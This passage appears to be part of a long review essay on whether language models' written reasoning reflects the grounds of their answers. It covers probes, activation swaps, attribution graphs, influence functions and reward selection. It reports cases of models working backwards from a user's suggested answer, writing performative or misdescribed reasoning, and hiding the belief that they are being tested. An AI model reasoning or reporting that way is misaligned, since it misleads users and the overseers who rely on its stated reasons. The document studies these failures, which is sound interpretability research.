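These averages can't settle an individual case, and the direct effect differs slightly from what F measures, because it adds the hint to reasoning the model wrote without one, whereas F removes the hint from reasoning the model wrote with one. The model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 per cent of the real ones. They therefore repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

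For Qwen-3-32B, a metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the suggested answer less likely once the hint was removed. If the model still gave that answer when the hint was present, its stated reasons can hardly explain why.

If F is low, the steps could have been the model's grounds, though perhaps poor ones. Someone eager to get home might misread a timetable and believe that their train arrives at 16:05. Their eagerness explains the misreading, but they still believe the train arrives then because of what they think they read. The same could be true of a model that wrote "1 hour 25" because a teacher's note nudged it to.

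But the model might have started from 16:05 and chosen "1 hour 25" because it leads there. Moving the steps to a question without the note wouldn't settle this, since the false conversion would lead to 16:05 in either case. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell whether it worked towards the answer or backwards from it.

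## Does the model use the content of its reasons internally?

A model that works towards its answer and one that works backwards from it can write exactly the same text, so any difference between them must lie in their activations. Researchers mainly study activations by training probes to read information from them, changing them and observing what the model writes, and drawing attribution graphs, which map which internal features contributed to an output and by what paths.

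### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A probe like the one Cox and colleagues used could test whether 16:15 can be read from the model's activations before it writes the first line of its working. If *h* is the list of activations at that point, the simplest probe gives each possible answer *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is a list of multipliers, one for each activation, *w*ᵢ · *h* is the sum of the activations after multiplication, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. A researcher adjusts the multipliers and constants to fit the model's answers to many questions about arrival times, then tests the probe on other questions.

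If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not have computed it yet. The activations also contain 14:40 and 95 minutes, and a complex enough probe could add them itself to get 16:15. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check the results against other methods.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from part of their reasoning. The first was a probe that learns which tokens matter most and combines their activations, since probes that used a single token did little better than guessing. The second was to cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once. The third was to use another model to check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer.

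On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. A value near 0 means the two rose at about the same rate.

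| | Recall questions | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident of its answer but writes as though it were still deciding. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was already above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

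In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Boppana and colleagues report that changes of mind and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but their figures show a weaker pattern. Such moments made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in the 215 confident responses and 4.5 per cent in the rest, so a good deal of the written doubt appeared in responses where the probe indicated no doubt.

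### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A model may carry information that plays no part in its answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied small models that work through intermediate steps in activations instead of words. Earlier researchers had found what looked like a search through the branches of a puzzle in one of these models, Coconut. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it. Removing all of Coconut's intermediate steps barely changed its accuracy on the puzzles, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

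Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined probes with edits to the text. They altered one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and measured the right answer's lead, which is the gap between its score and that of the best wrong answer. If L is the lead with the original reasoning and L′ the lead with the altered version, their measure is

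D = 100 × (L − L′) / |L|.

A value of 100 means the lead disappeared, and a negative value means it grew. The table gives the average for three small models on 100 problems per task, with the step at which altering the text had the largest effect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 96.7 (step 6 of 8) | 96.1 (5 of 8) | 61.5 (6 of 8) |
| Logic with invented words | 20.6 (16 of 16) | 84.3 (16 of 16) | −52.5 (11 of 16) |
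| Matching brackets | 3.0 (11 of 12) | 9.5 (11 of 12) | 12.5 (9 of 12) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning, after which further steps contribute little or do harm. But the peaks in their table range from 63 to 100 per cent. On the logic problems, influence peaked at the last step for two of the models, so the conclusion about later steps does not apply to them. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they delete the rest of the text, they cannot tell whether a low score means that the altered step did not matter or that the steps before it were already enough.

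They take Gemma's negative score to mean that its answers did not depend on its reasoning. But an edit that increases the right answer's lead by half has had a large effect. One of their edits changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The "No" might push a model towards "False", the right answer to their sample problem.

Ye and colleagues' most striking result came from probing Gemma on the bracket task, in which the model reads a string such as "[{<" and must give the next closing bracket. This requires keeping track of how many brackets are still open. A probe could read that number from Gemma's activations 82 per cent of the time, yet the model got none of the problems right. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma represents the number correctly but can't turn it into an answer. A simpler possibility is that the probe only detected what the model had just written, since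 each written step states the number, as in "stack depth is 2", and the probe read the activations at the end of the step. An accuracy of exactly zero is also suspicious on a task where a guess would sometimes be right, and may reflect a problem with the format of Gemma's answers.

### Changing what the model represents

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations that carry it without changing the text. Researchers used this method to show that Othello-GPT's moves depended on its internal representation of the board. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that also reads images. The experimenters showed the model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When they changed the activations related to the country from Canada to Greece,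 it answered "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed when the question was about the code of the capital's airport.

A swap of this kind is more informative than a deletion, because random damage would hardly lead the model to Attica. In the train example, an experimenter would leave "15:40" in the text and replace the activations that represent it with ones for 15:50. If the model then wrote 16:25, the time it represented would have made the difference, and not just the characters on the page. (Editing the text can't separate these, because it changes both.)

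Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used deletion, but they selected what to delete with more care. They compared two runs of a model on the same question. In one it answered directly, and in the other it answered after written reasoning. In both, they took the activations at the point where the model gives its answer and passed them through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept. They then removed from the direct run every feature that was active in both runs. If *y* is the answer, *r* the original activations and *r*′ the activations without the shared features, the effect is

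Δ*p* = P(*y* | *r*) − P(*y* | *r*′).

The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on school word problems, logic questions and two sets of science questions. Removing the shared features made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on the logic questions, removing the shared features had 96 per cent of the effect of removing every feature active in the direct run.

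The overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of this effect. Wang and colleagues divided the cases at the median, so half count as having a large effect by definition. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54 per cent had a large effect, only 1.08 times the overall share. The features that mattered also did not always correspond to anything stated in the reasoning. On a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma 2 9B included one for translations from Chinese into English, although the reasoning concerned only what the passage implied.

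The experiment shows that the model draws on many of the same concepts whether or not it writes out its reasoning. It is weaker evidence on whether the written reasons were the grounds of its answer, since the main test removed features from a run that contained no written reasons. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the run with reasoning and found similarly large effects. But they used only questions that the model answered the same way in both runs, so it could reach the same answer without writing out its reasoning. In the train example, the shared features might represent times of day and addition. Without them the model would probably fail, but that would not show whether it had added 35 minutes to the 15:40 it wrote down or worked from the question.

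### Tracing a route through the model

Attribution graphs can suggest to researchers what to look for, whereas probes and interventions require them to decide in advance. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released that model in October 2024 as a light, inexpensive one, so the results are from a two-year-old model that was not the most capable even at release.

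The researchers train a replacement model, which imitates the original but does part of its computation with 30 million features that people can more easily interpret. For a given text, they copy the original's attention patterns into the replacement and add a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, discard the small contributions, and group and label the features that remain. The graph this produces is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or exchanging features in the original.

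When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used the intermediate step, Texas, as well as the direct route.

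This method could identify the model that memorised "16:15" after "35". In its graph, "35" would lead straight to "16:15" and the 15:40 would contribute nothing. In the graph of a model that adds, both numbers would feed into features for their sum. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they try, and that even then the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

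### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for 36 + 59 and computes the answer along two routes at once. One estimates the size of the total, going from "about 36" and "about 60" to "about 92". The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table to get from 6 and 9 to a total ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, but the graph shows nothing resembling carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data. Researchers use tests of introspection to examine how general this failure is.

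The explanation is mostly wrong about the method the model used, but it is still a sound argument for 95. It is also right about the most basic ground, since the model answered 95 because the numbers were 36 and 59. A person who sees at a glance that the total is 95 might likewise describe the method they learned at school. We would conclude that they had misdescribed how they did the sum but still had a reason for their answer. A false report does more harm when the reader relies on the intermediate steps, as in a long proof, because it then gives grounds other than the actual ones.

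The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model used the same small piece of arithmetic in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic, which makes the by-product view harder to defend than if the model had only memorised separate links from questions to answers.

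### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another case, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one.

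For comparison, they gave the model a problem containing the square root of 64, which it can calculate. It always found 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though its written reasoning sometimes included second thoughts.

The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. Someone who checked the model's working would find 0.8 correct to one decimal place and might well conclude that the model had calculated it. Editing the text would not reveal that the model chose 0.8 to suit its answer. The model presumably does multiply the written 0.8 by 5, so changing it to 0.6 should change the answer to 3. Only the internal evidence reveals how the model chose the number, and the same kind of evidence would settle the case of the teacher's note and the wrong conversion.

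Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model took up the user's suggestion, because their method copies attention patterns without tracing what caused them. They also chose the example with a clear idea of what they would find. Detecting backward reasoning that nobody suspects is harder.

### Is the reasoning in the text at all?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses about how a model reasons over several steps: through the text it writes, through the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, or through a series of internal states that the text only partly reflects. Based on evidence like the above, Wang argues that the third should be the default hypothesis.

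A model's written reasoning is often an unreliable record of how it reached its answer, since models leave out influences and sometimes work backwards from an answer. In studies the paper cites, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. Others improved accuracy without any written steps by amplifying a few features associated with reasoning. In larger models, this helped nearly as much as written reasoning does. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why changing those particular features should help.

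Newer models make the thesis more plausible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can solve the whole train problem in its activations, it may write the steps only because training rewarded answers that included them.

Even so, "latent, not the chain of thought" is a misleading contrast. A written step can affect the answer only by affecting activations, so if the text matters, we should expect to find changes in activations. A spoken argument likewise persuades people by affecting their brains. The model represents 15:40 as the time reached so far partly because it has written "15:40". On hard problems, where editing the text changes the answer, the written steps are part of the model's internal computation of the answer, because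 later activations depend on them.

Wang concedes much of this. Wang treats results from probes alone as suggestive, and accepts that the reasoning may happen through the text in tasks that force a model to write down intermediate results. Wang also says it would count against the thesis if experiments showed that changing the text has more effect than changing the activations, with the amount of computation held equal.

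A model's answer can also change after a probe has predicted it with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe initially predicted option B, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning compared Python 3 with Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

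It isn't clear whether writing the correction changed the model's answer or reported a change that had already happened. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the reconsiderations reported earlier changes. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. Both patterns depended heavily on how Boppana and colleagues defined a shift and on how many steps they looked ahead.

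Reasons that come after a guess may still become grounds for the answer. Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and once they have a proof, they believe it at least partly because of the proof. Similarly, if 16:15 could be read from the activations before the first line, the model might have started with an estimate and then confirmed it by adding. As with any check that leaves an answer unchanged, whether the sum became a ground for the answer depends on whether the model would have given up 16:15 if the sum had come out differently, which the probe doesn't measure.

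### Grounds are propositions

Even with a complete and accurate attribution graph for the train answer, researchers would still have to work out the model's reasons from it. A ground is a proposition, such as that the train leaves at 14:40, and can be true or false, whereas nodes in such graphs have labels like "Texas", "capital" and "ends in 5", which can't be.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, or thinking it 70 per cent likely. People explain one another mainly in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to be central for AI too. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. He also assesses how far probes, sparse autoencoders and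 written reasoning can do this.

The model's attitude toward a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. If a teacher suggests in a note that a train arrives at 16:05, a probe might find that time in the model's activations. The model might be representing it as the teacher's opinion, a possibility to check, the answer that will please the user, or the time the train arrives. We would say the model believes the train arrives at 16:05 only in the last case. We could not tell from a log that recorded only "16:05" whether the model was persuaded by the note or merely went along with it.

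The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" in the Dallas graph would look the same whether the model believes that Dallas is in Texas or only associates the two, and Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models have only associations. Replacing Texas with California provides better evidence of belief, because it shows that the step from a state to its capital works for other states as well. It still doesn't show that the model takes one fact to support another, as Boghossian's condition would require, and none of these experiments looked for an internal state of this kind.

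Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern inside the model, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. Researchers have found many vehicles for objects and properties. They still need to explain how these combine into vehicles for facts, and what gives any vehicle its content.

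They also doubt that a network has one correct description. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct description. If that holds for models too, then "the model estimated the total and looked up the last digit" and "the model added 36 and 59" can both be true. A model might then have reasons that appear nowhere in a detailed graph, only in a coarser description. But anyone who offers the coarser description must still show that it predicts what the model does when the facts change.

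### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools do produce words, such as the Jacobian lens, which lists words for concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses. In the train example, the lens might show "15:40" at a point where the model hasn't written any such time. But the lens only lists words, so the reader has to guess how they relate to each other.

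In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these findings by other means.

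This comes closer to thought logging, because a sentence such as "the model believes this is a test" names both an attitude and a proposition. But the description is also text written by a language model, and the training doesn't directly reward it for being true. A description could contain enough accurate detail for a good reconstruction and still include a false sentence. The describing model might also infer from the topic what someone would probably be thinking, and write that.

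According to Lindsey's update of December 2026, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team is no longer a full account of a model's mechanisms, because this has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Researchers can at least use a translation to choose an experiment. If an activation's description has the model working from 15:40, they can change the time to 15:50, have the second copy turn the edited description into an activation, and insert that activation into the model. An answer of 16:25 would be evidence that the translation was right and that the model was using the time described.

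## Does an origin in training make the reasons idle?

Suppose changing the time inside the model changed its answer. A defender of the by-product view could still object that the stated reasons are idle, because training already explains why the model writes such steps and uses them. Whether this objection is right depends on what the model learned in training and why training kept it.

### Estimating the effect of one document

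Training data attribution estimates how much particular training documents contributed to a particular output. The direct method is to retrain the model without a document and see how the output changes, but this is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate that change without retraining.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the calculation. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. Suppose one training example *z* counted slightly more in that average. The loss on a query *q*, the text whose origin the researcher wants to know, would then change at the rate

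*I*(*z*, *q*) = −∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

The query's gradient, ∇L(*q*), lists how fast the loss on the query would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights. ∇L(*z*) lists the same for the training example. The Hessian, H, records how the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(*z*) by the inverse of H gives how far the example moves the weights, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. A negative result means the example makes the query's text more likely.

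For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which estimates a typical value from the training values 2, 4 and 9. Its loss on a value *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 5. The gradient for the value 9 is then 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature is 1. Because the estimate is θ, its own gradient is 1, which replaces the query's gradient in the formula. The rate is therefore −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. Removing the 9 lowers its share of the average by 1/3, so the formula predicts a shift of −4/3, or about −1.33. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

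The prediction falls short because the formula takes the rate of change at the start and assumes that it stays the same. If ε is the extra importance of the 9, the exact estimate is

θ(ε) = (5 + 9ε) / (1 + ε).

This changes at a rate of 4 when ε is 0 and at a rate of 9 when ε reaches −1/3, because the training value 9 also made the estimate less sensitive to changes in weight. With a thousand training values instead of three, the prediction for removing one of them would be only 0.1 per cent too small.

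Influence functions have errors in language models that more data does not fix. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the standard formula is comparatively inaccurate for models with very many weights, and proposes a correction. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion weights, so its Hessian would have 52 billion rows and columns. They therefore used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and leaves out the attention weights. The formula also assumes that training has found a single best set of weights, which it normally hasn't. Grosse and colleagues say that, for this reason, influence functions match actual retraining poorly and instead estimate the effect of a small adjustment near the trained weights.

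Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a model's weights can change without a matching change in its behaviour. However, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the examples ranked most influential from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. The rankings therefore contain some information, but the score of any one document is not very reliable.

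### Pages with the answer and pages with the method

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many training documents, which suggests that models don't typically produce their text by reciting a few of them. In larger models, the influential documents shared less of the query's wording and more of its meaning. But one result looks more like association, because a document had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. By contrast, a person who reads that the 14:40 train arrives at 16:15 can also say which train arrives at 16:15.

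Ruis and colleagues applied the method to reasoning. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, 40 questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 required simple mathematics with written steps. The researchers then searched for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents.

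| | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion model | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found that the data did include the result of one of the steps, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. Highly ranked documents often showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, these documents included code and textbook problems with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). For the larger model, such documents appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed.

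Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed influential documents that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern, which let them test whether influence functions picked out sentences the model had needed.

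For grammar, between 30 and 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern, depending on which one was tested. For facts, the highest figure was 35 per cent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the influential sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. A document can therefore influence the answer even to a purely factual question without stating that answer. This weakens the inference from the missing answers in Ruis and colleagues' study, but not their evidence that documents about a method influenced the answers to many questions of the same type.

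In the train example, suppose attribution finds a page with the question of when the 14:40 arrives if it takes 95 minutes, and the answer 16:15. The model may have memorised the page, and its steps may have played no part. Suppose attribution instead finds pages on clock arithmetic, such as a worksheet on carrying 60 minutes over to the next hour. If none of them mentions this train or this sum, the model can't have copied 16:15 from them. It more likely learned a method and applied it to the times in the question.

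Neither finding would be conclusive. Pupils learn general methods from worked examples, and a model could likewise learn to add times partly from a page with this exact sum. Pages about a method can also be about the wrong one. If the influential pages were about adding decimals, they might explain why a model added 14.40 and 0.95 and answered 15:35. Even a model that has learned clock arithmetic may take this particular answer from memory. Influence functions indicate where an ability came from, but an attribution graph can show whether the model used it on a particular occasion.

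Later work has examined the written reasoning on which developers fine-tune models. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 17,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on the model's performance in mathematics and also helped with programming. When the researchers shifted the mixture towards harder mathematics and easier programming, the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 10 to 20 per cent, which is encouraging but amounts to only about three more problems out of 30.

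They also estimated the influence of single sentences by deleting a sentence from a training example and recalculating the example's influence. Sentences that begin a search for another approach after the reasoning has reached the right answer turned out to be helpful. Such a sentence doesn't change the solution it appears in, but a model trained on it may learn a habit that corrects mistakes in other solutions.

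### Training on reasoning about a different problem

The strongest evidence that training can produce idle reasoning comes from models trained on reasoning that has nothing to do with the question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* solved it, and the path. The record lists every square the algorithm considers, with its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal. A program can check each entry, which is rarely possible with reasoning in ordinary English.

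They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the search records between mazes, so that every record described the wrong maze. The table shows how many new mazes the models solved. Each column covers models trained and tested on the same type of maze.

| Search records in the training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported |
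| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on exchanged records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct records. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes found a right path after an invalid record, in 2.3 per cent of correct solutions for mazes without loops and 18.9 per cent for mazes with loops.

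Based on this and similar results, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling the text a "reasoning trace". In one experiment, they fine-tuned ordinary language models to answer questions and found that training on incorrect steps with right answers worked better than training on correct steps. They think the text may be a learned addition to the prompt, which makes a right answer more likely but doesn't have to mean anything to a reader. When the text does make sense as reasoning, they say, that may be an accident.

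These experiments refute the argument that written steps must be working as a model's reasons because the model does better when it writes them. Levy and colleagues allow for steps that help without working as reasons by distinguishing reasoning tokens, which carry a computation forward, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. The exchanged records may also have helped during training by giving the models practice with grids and neighbouring squares, since they still described some maze correctly.

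It doesn't follow that the steps are idle in other models. A model whose training always paired a maze with the wrong record could gain nothing from the record's content and so could learn to ignore it, whereas a model trained on correct records could learn to rely on them. Valmeekam and colleagues' own results fit this. Accuracy fell when they exchanged only some of the records and recovered once they had exchanged most of them. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, but a mixture would also harm a model that was using the content, because it could no longer distinguish correct records from wrong ones.

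The test for validity is also strict, because a single wrong entry invalidates a record that may run to thousands of tokens. A better test of whether the model trained on correct records uses them would be to alter an entry and see whether the path changes. Similar edits have changed language models' answers on hard problems, and Cheng and colleagues found that weaker models could complete derivations that stronger ones had begun. Those results are hard to explain if the steps are only a private prompt.

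### What reward training selects

DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero did not depend on whether its steps were true, but they did affect which steps survived. To see how, imagine a simplified procedure in which developers keep only the runs that end in a right answer and train the model to reproduce them. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's method is close to this. If P(*r*) is the share of runs with reasoning of type *r*, the share after one round is

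P′(*r*) = P(*r*) × P(right | *r*) / P(right).

As an invented example, suppose a model writes sound steps 30 per cent of the time and is then right in 90 per cent of cases. The rest of the time it writes loosely related text and is right in 50 per cent. If the accuracy of each type of text stays the same, the share of sound steps rises to 44 per cent after one round, 58 after two and 89 after five. If the model were right equally often with either type, their shares would not change.

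This is selection in much the same sense as in biology. Sound steps spread if they produce more right answers than the alternatives do.

But a model may do just as well without sound written steps. On an easy problem, it may be right whatever it writes. On some harder ones, it may need only the extra computation that more tokens allow, or a private code. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their model for mazes with randomly placed walls by rewarding correct answers, the share solved rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of correct solutions with a valid search record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For mazes without loops, where almost all records were valid from the start, validity stayed about the same.

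Training is most likely to produce sound reasoning steps when the model can't find the answer without them and the training problems are too varied to memorise. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer can produce reasoning, but, in the words of its full title, "only with the right data". Its experiments with language models used much the same rewards as DeepSeek's and gave the models no instructions on how to reason.

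Another danger is that a text can earn a reward by being convincing when people or other models judge the reply. The share of each type of text in the next round would then depend on P(approved | *r*) instead of P(right | *r*). Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which participants could not check a model's answers. Seeing the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Training on such judgements could favour the confident working that leads to 16:05 over an admission that the model isn't sure.

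Selection also needs existing behaviour to select from. DeepSeek drew attention to moments when its model appeared to stop and reconsider, and many people took these as a product of reward training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of several open models. It usually came from earlier training texts, including reasoning written by other models. Reward training then made the word much more common in some models, but in others it removed the word or barely changed how often it appeared. In OLMo-3, reward training made "wait" more likely to follow an error that the researchers had planted, but also more likely to appear as a false alarm. The word became more responsive to reasons for reconsidering, but it was still not a reliable sign that there was one.

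Tracing a habit to the particular rewarded texts that taught it is harder still. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small model by rewarding it for answering one invented word with another. In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the specially rewarded texts had weakened the habit, while leaving out others at random had no effect, so the specially rewarded texts had helped cause it. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the habit, did about as well as the attribution methods designed to find its cause. Those methods were mostly detecting when the model had learned a lot rather than which texts it had learned from. So nobody can yet say with much confidence which rewarded solutions taught a model to add times.

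### Lewis on natural selection

In the 1960 version of his chapter, Lewis considered whether natural selection could have produced human reason. According to Smilde, he examined this defence of naturalism alongside two others, experience and everyday practice. Lewis argued that before selection shaped them, human thoughts were only responses to stimuli, and that selection could only make those responses more useful. An eye gives a far more useful response to light than a light-sensitive spot does, but he thought that neither the eye's response nor any improvement on it would be knowledge of light.

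Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and a false belief can sometimes do that. Reward training avoids part of this difficulty when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, because the reward goes to the right answer. Training is therefore more closely tied to truth than evolution is, but only for questions whose answers a program can check.

Lewis would reply that the model has only acquired better responses, and that no improvement can turn a response into a different kind of thing. That second claim is doubtful. The network trained on modular addition got better at new sums because it had switched from memorizing answers to calculating them. Selection for right answers can therefore replace a memorized link between question and answer with a process in which each number affects the answer as it should.

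Lewis's example of an axiom is harder to answer. He believed that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, not merely because he had never found an exception, but because he saw that it must be so. A model rewarded for right answers has, in effect, only a record of what has worked. If having reasons requires seeing that a conclusion must follow, success in training doesn't show that a model has them. But Lewis's argument applies to every mind shaped by selection, so someone who thinks human reason evolved can't use it against models alone.

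### When the origin matters

The objection that training makes the reasons idle depends on treating an explanation of a model's habit as a full explanation of each answer. Training may explain why a model adds a journey time to a departure time. It can't by itself explain why the model answered 16:15 today, since the same training would have led it to answer 16:25 if the train had left at 14:50. The explanation of today's answer has to include the actual departure time, 14:40. Similarly, if someone who learned addition at school worked out the arrival time, few people would say that the lessons replaced the departure time as the reason for the answer.

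Grounds may also help explain how the habit formed. If training kept this way of adding because it gave right answers, and it gave right answers because the steps support them, then that support is part of why the model adds this way. This partly meets Lewis's demand that grounds make a difference. Which habits the rewards strengthened depended on which ones led to true answers, even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that rewards change a model as extinction and counterconditioning change an animal.

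Training counts against a model's stated reasons when it would have led the model to write them even if they were false or did not support the answer. Anscombe allowed for this when she said that a cause can indicate bad reasoning if people know that it usually produces unreasonable opinions. In the example of the memorised page, the model would have answered 16:15 even if the steps had been wrong.

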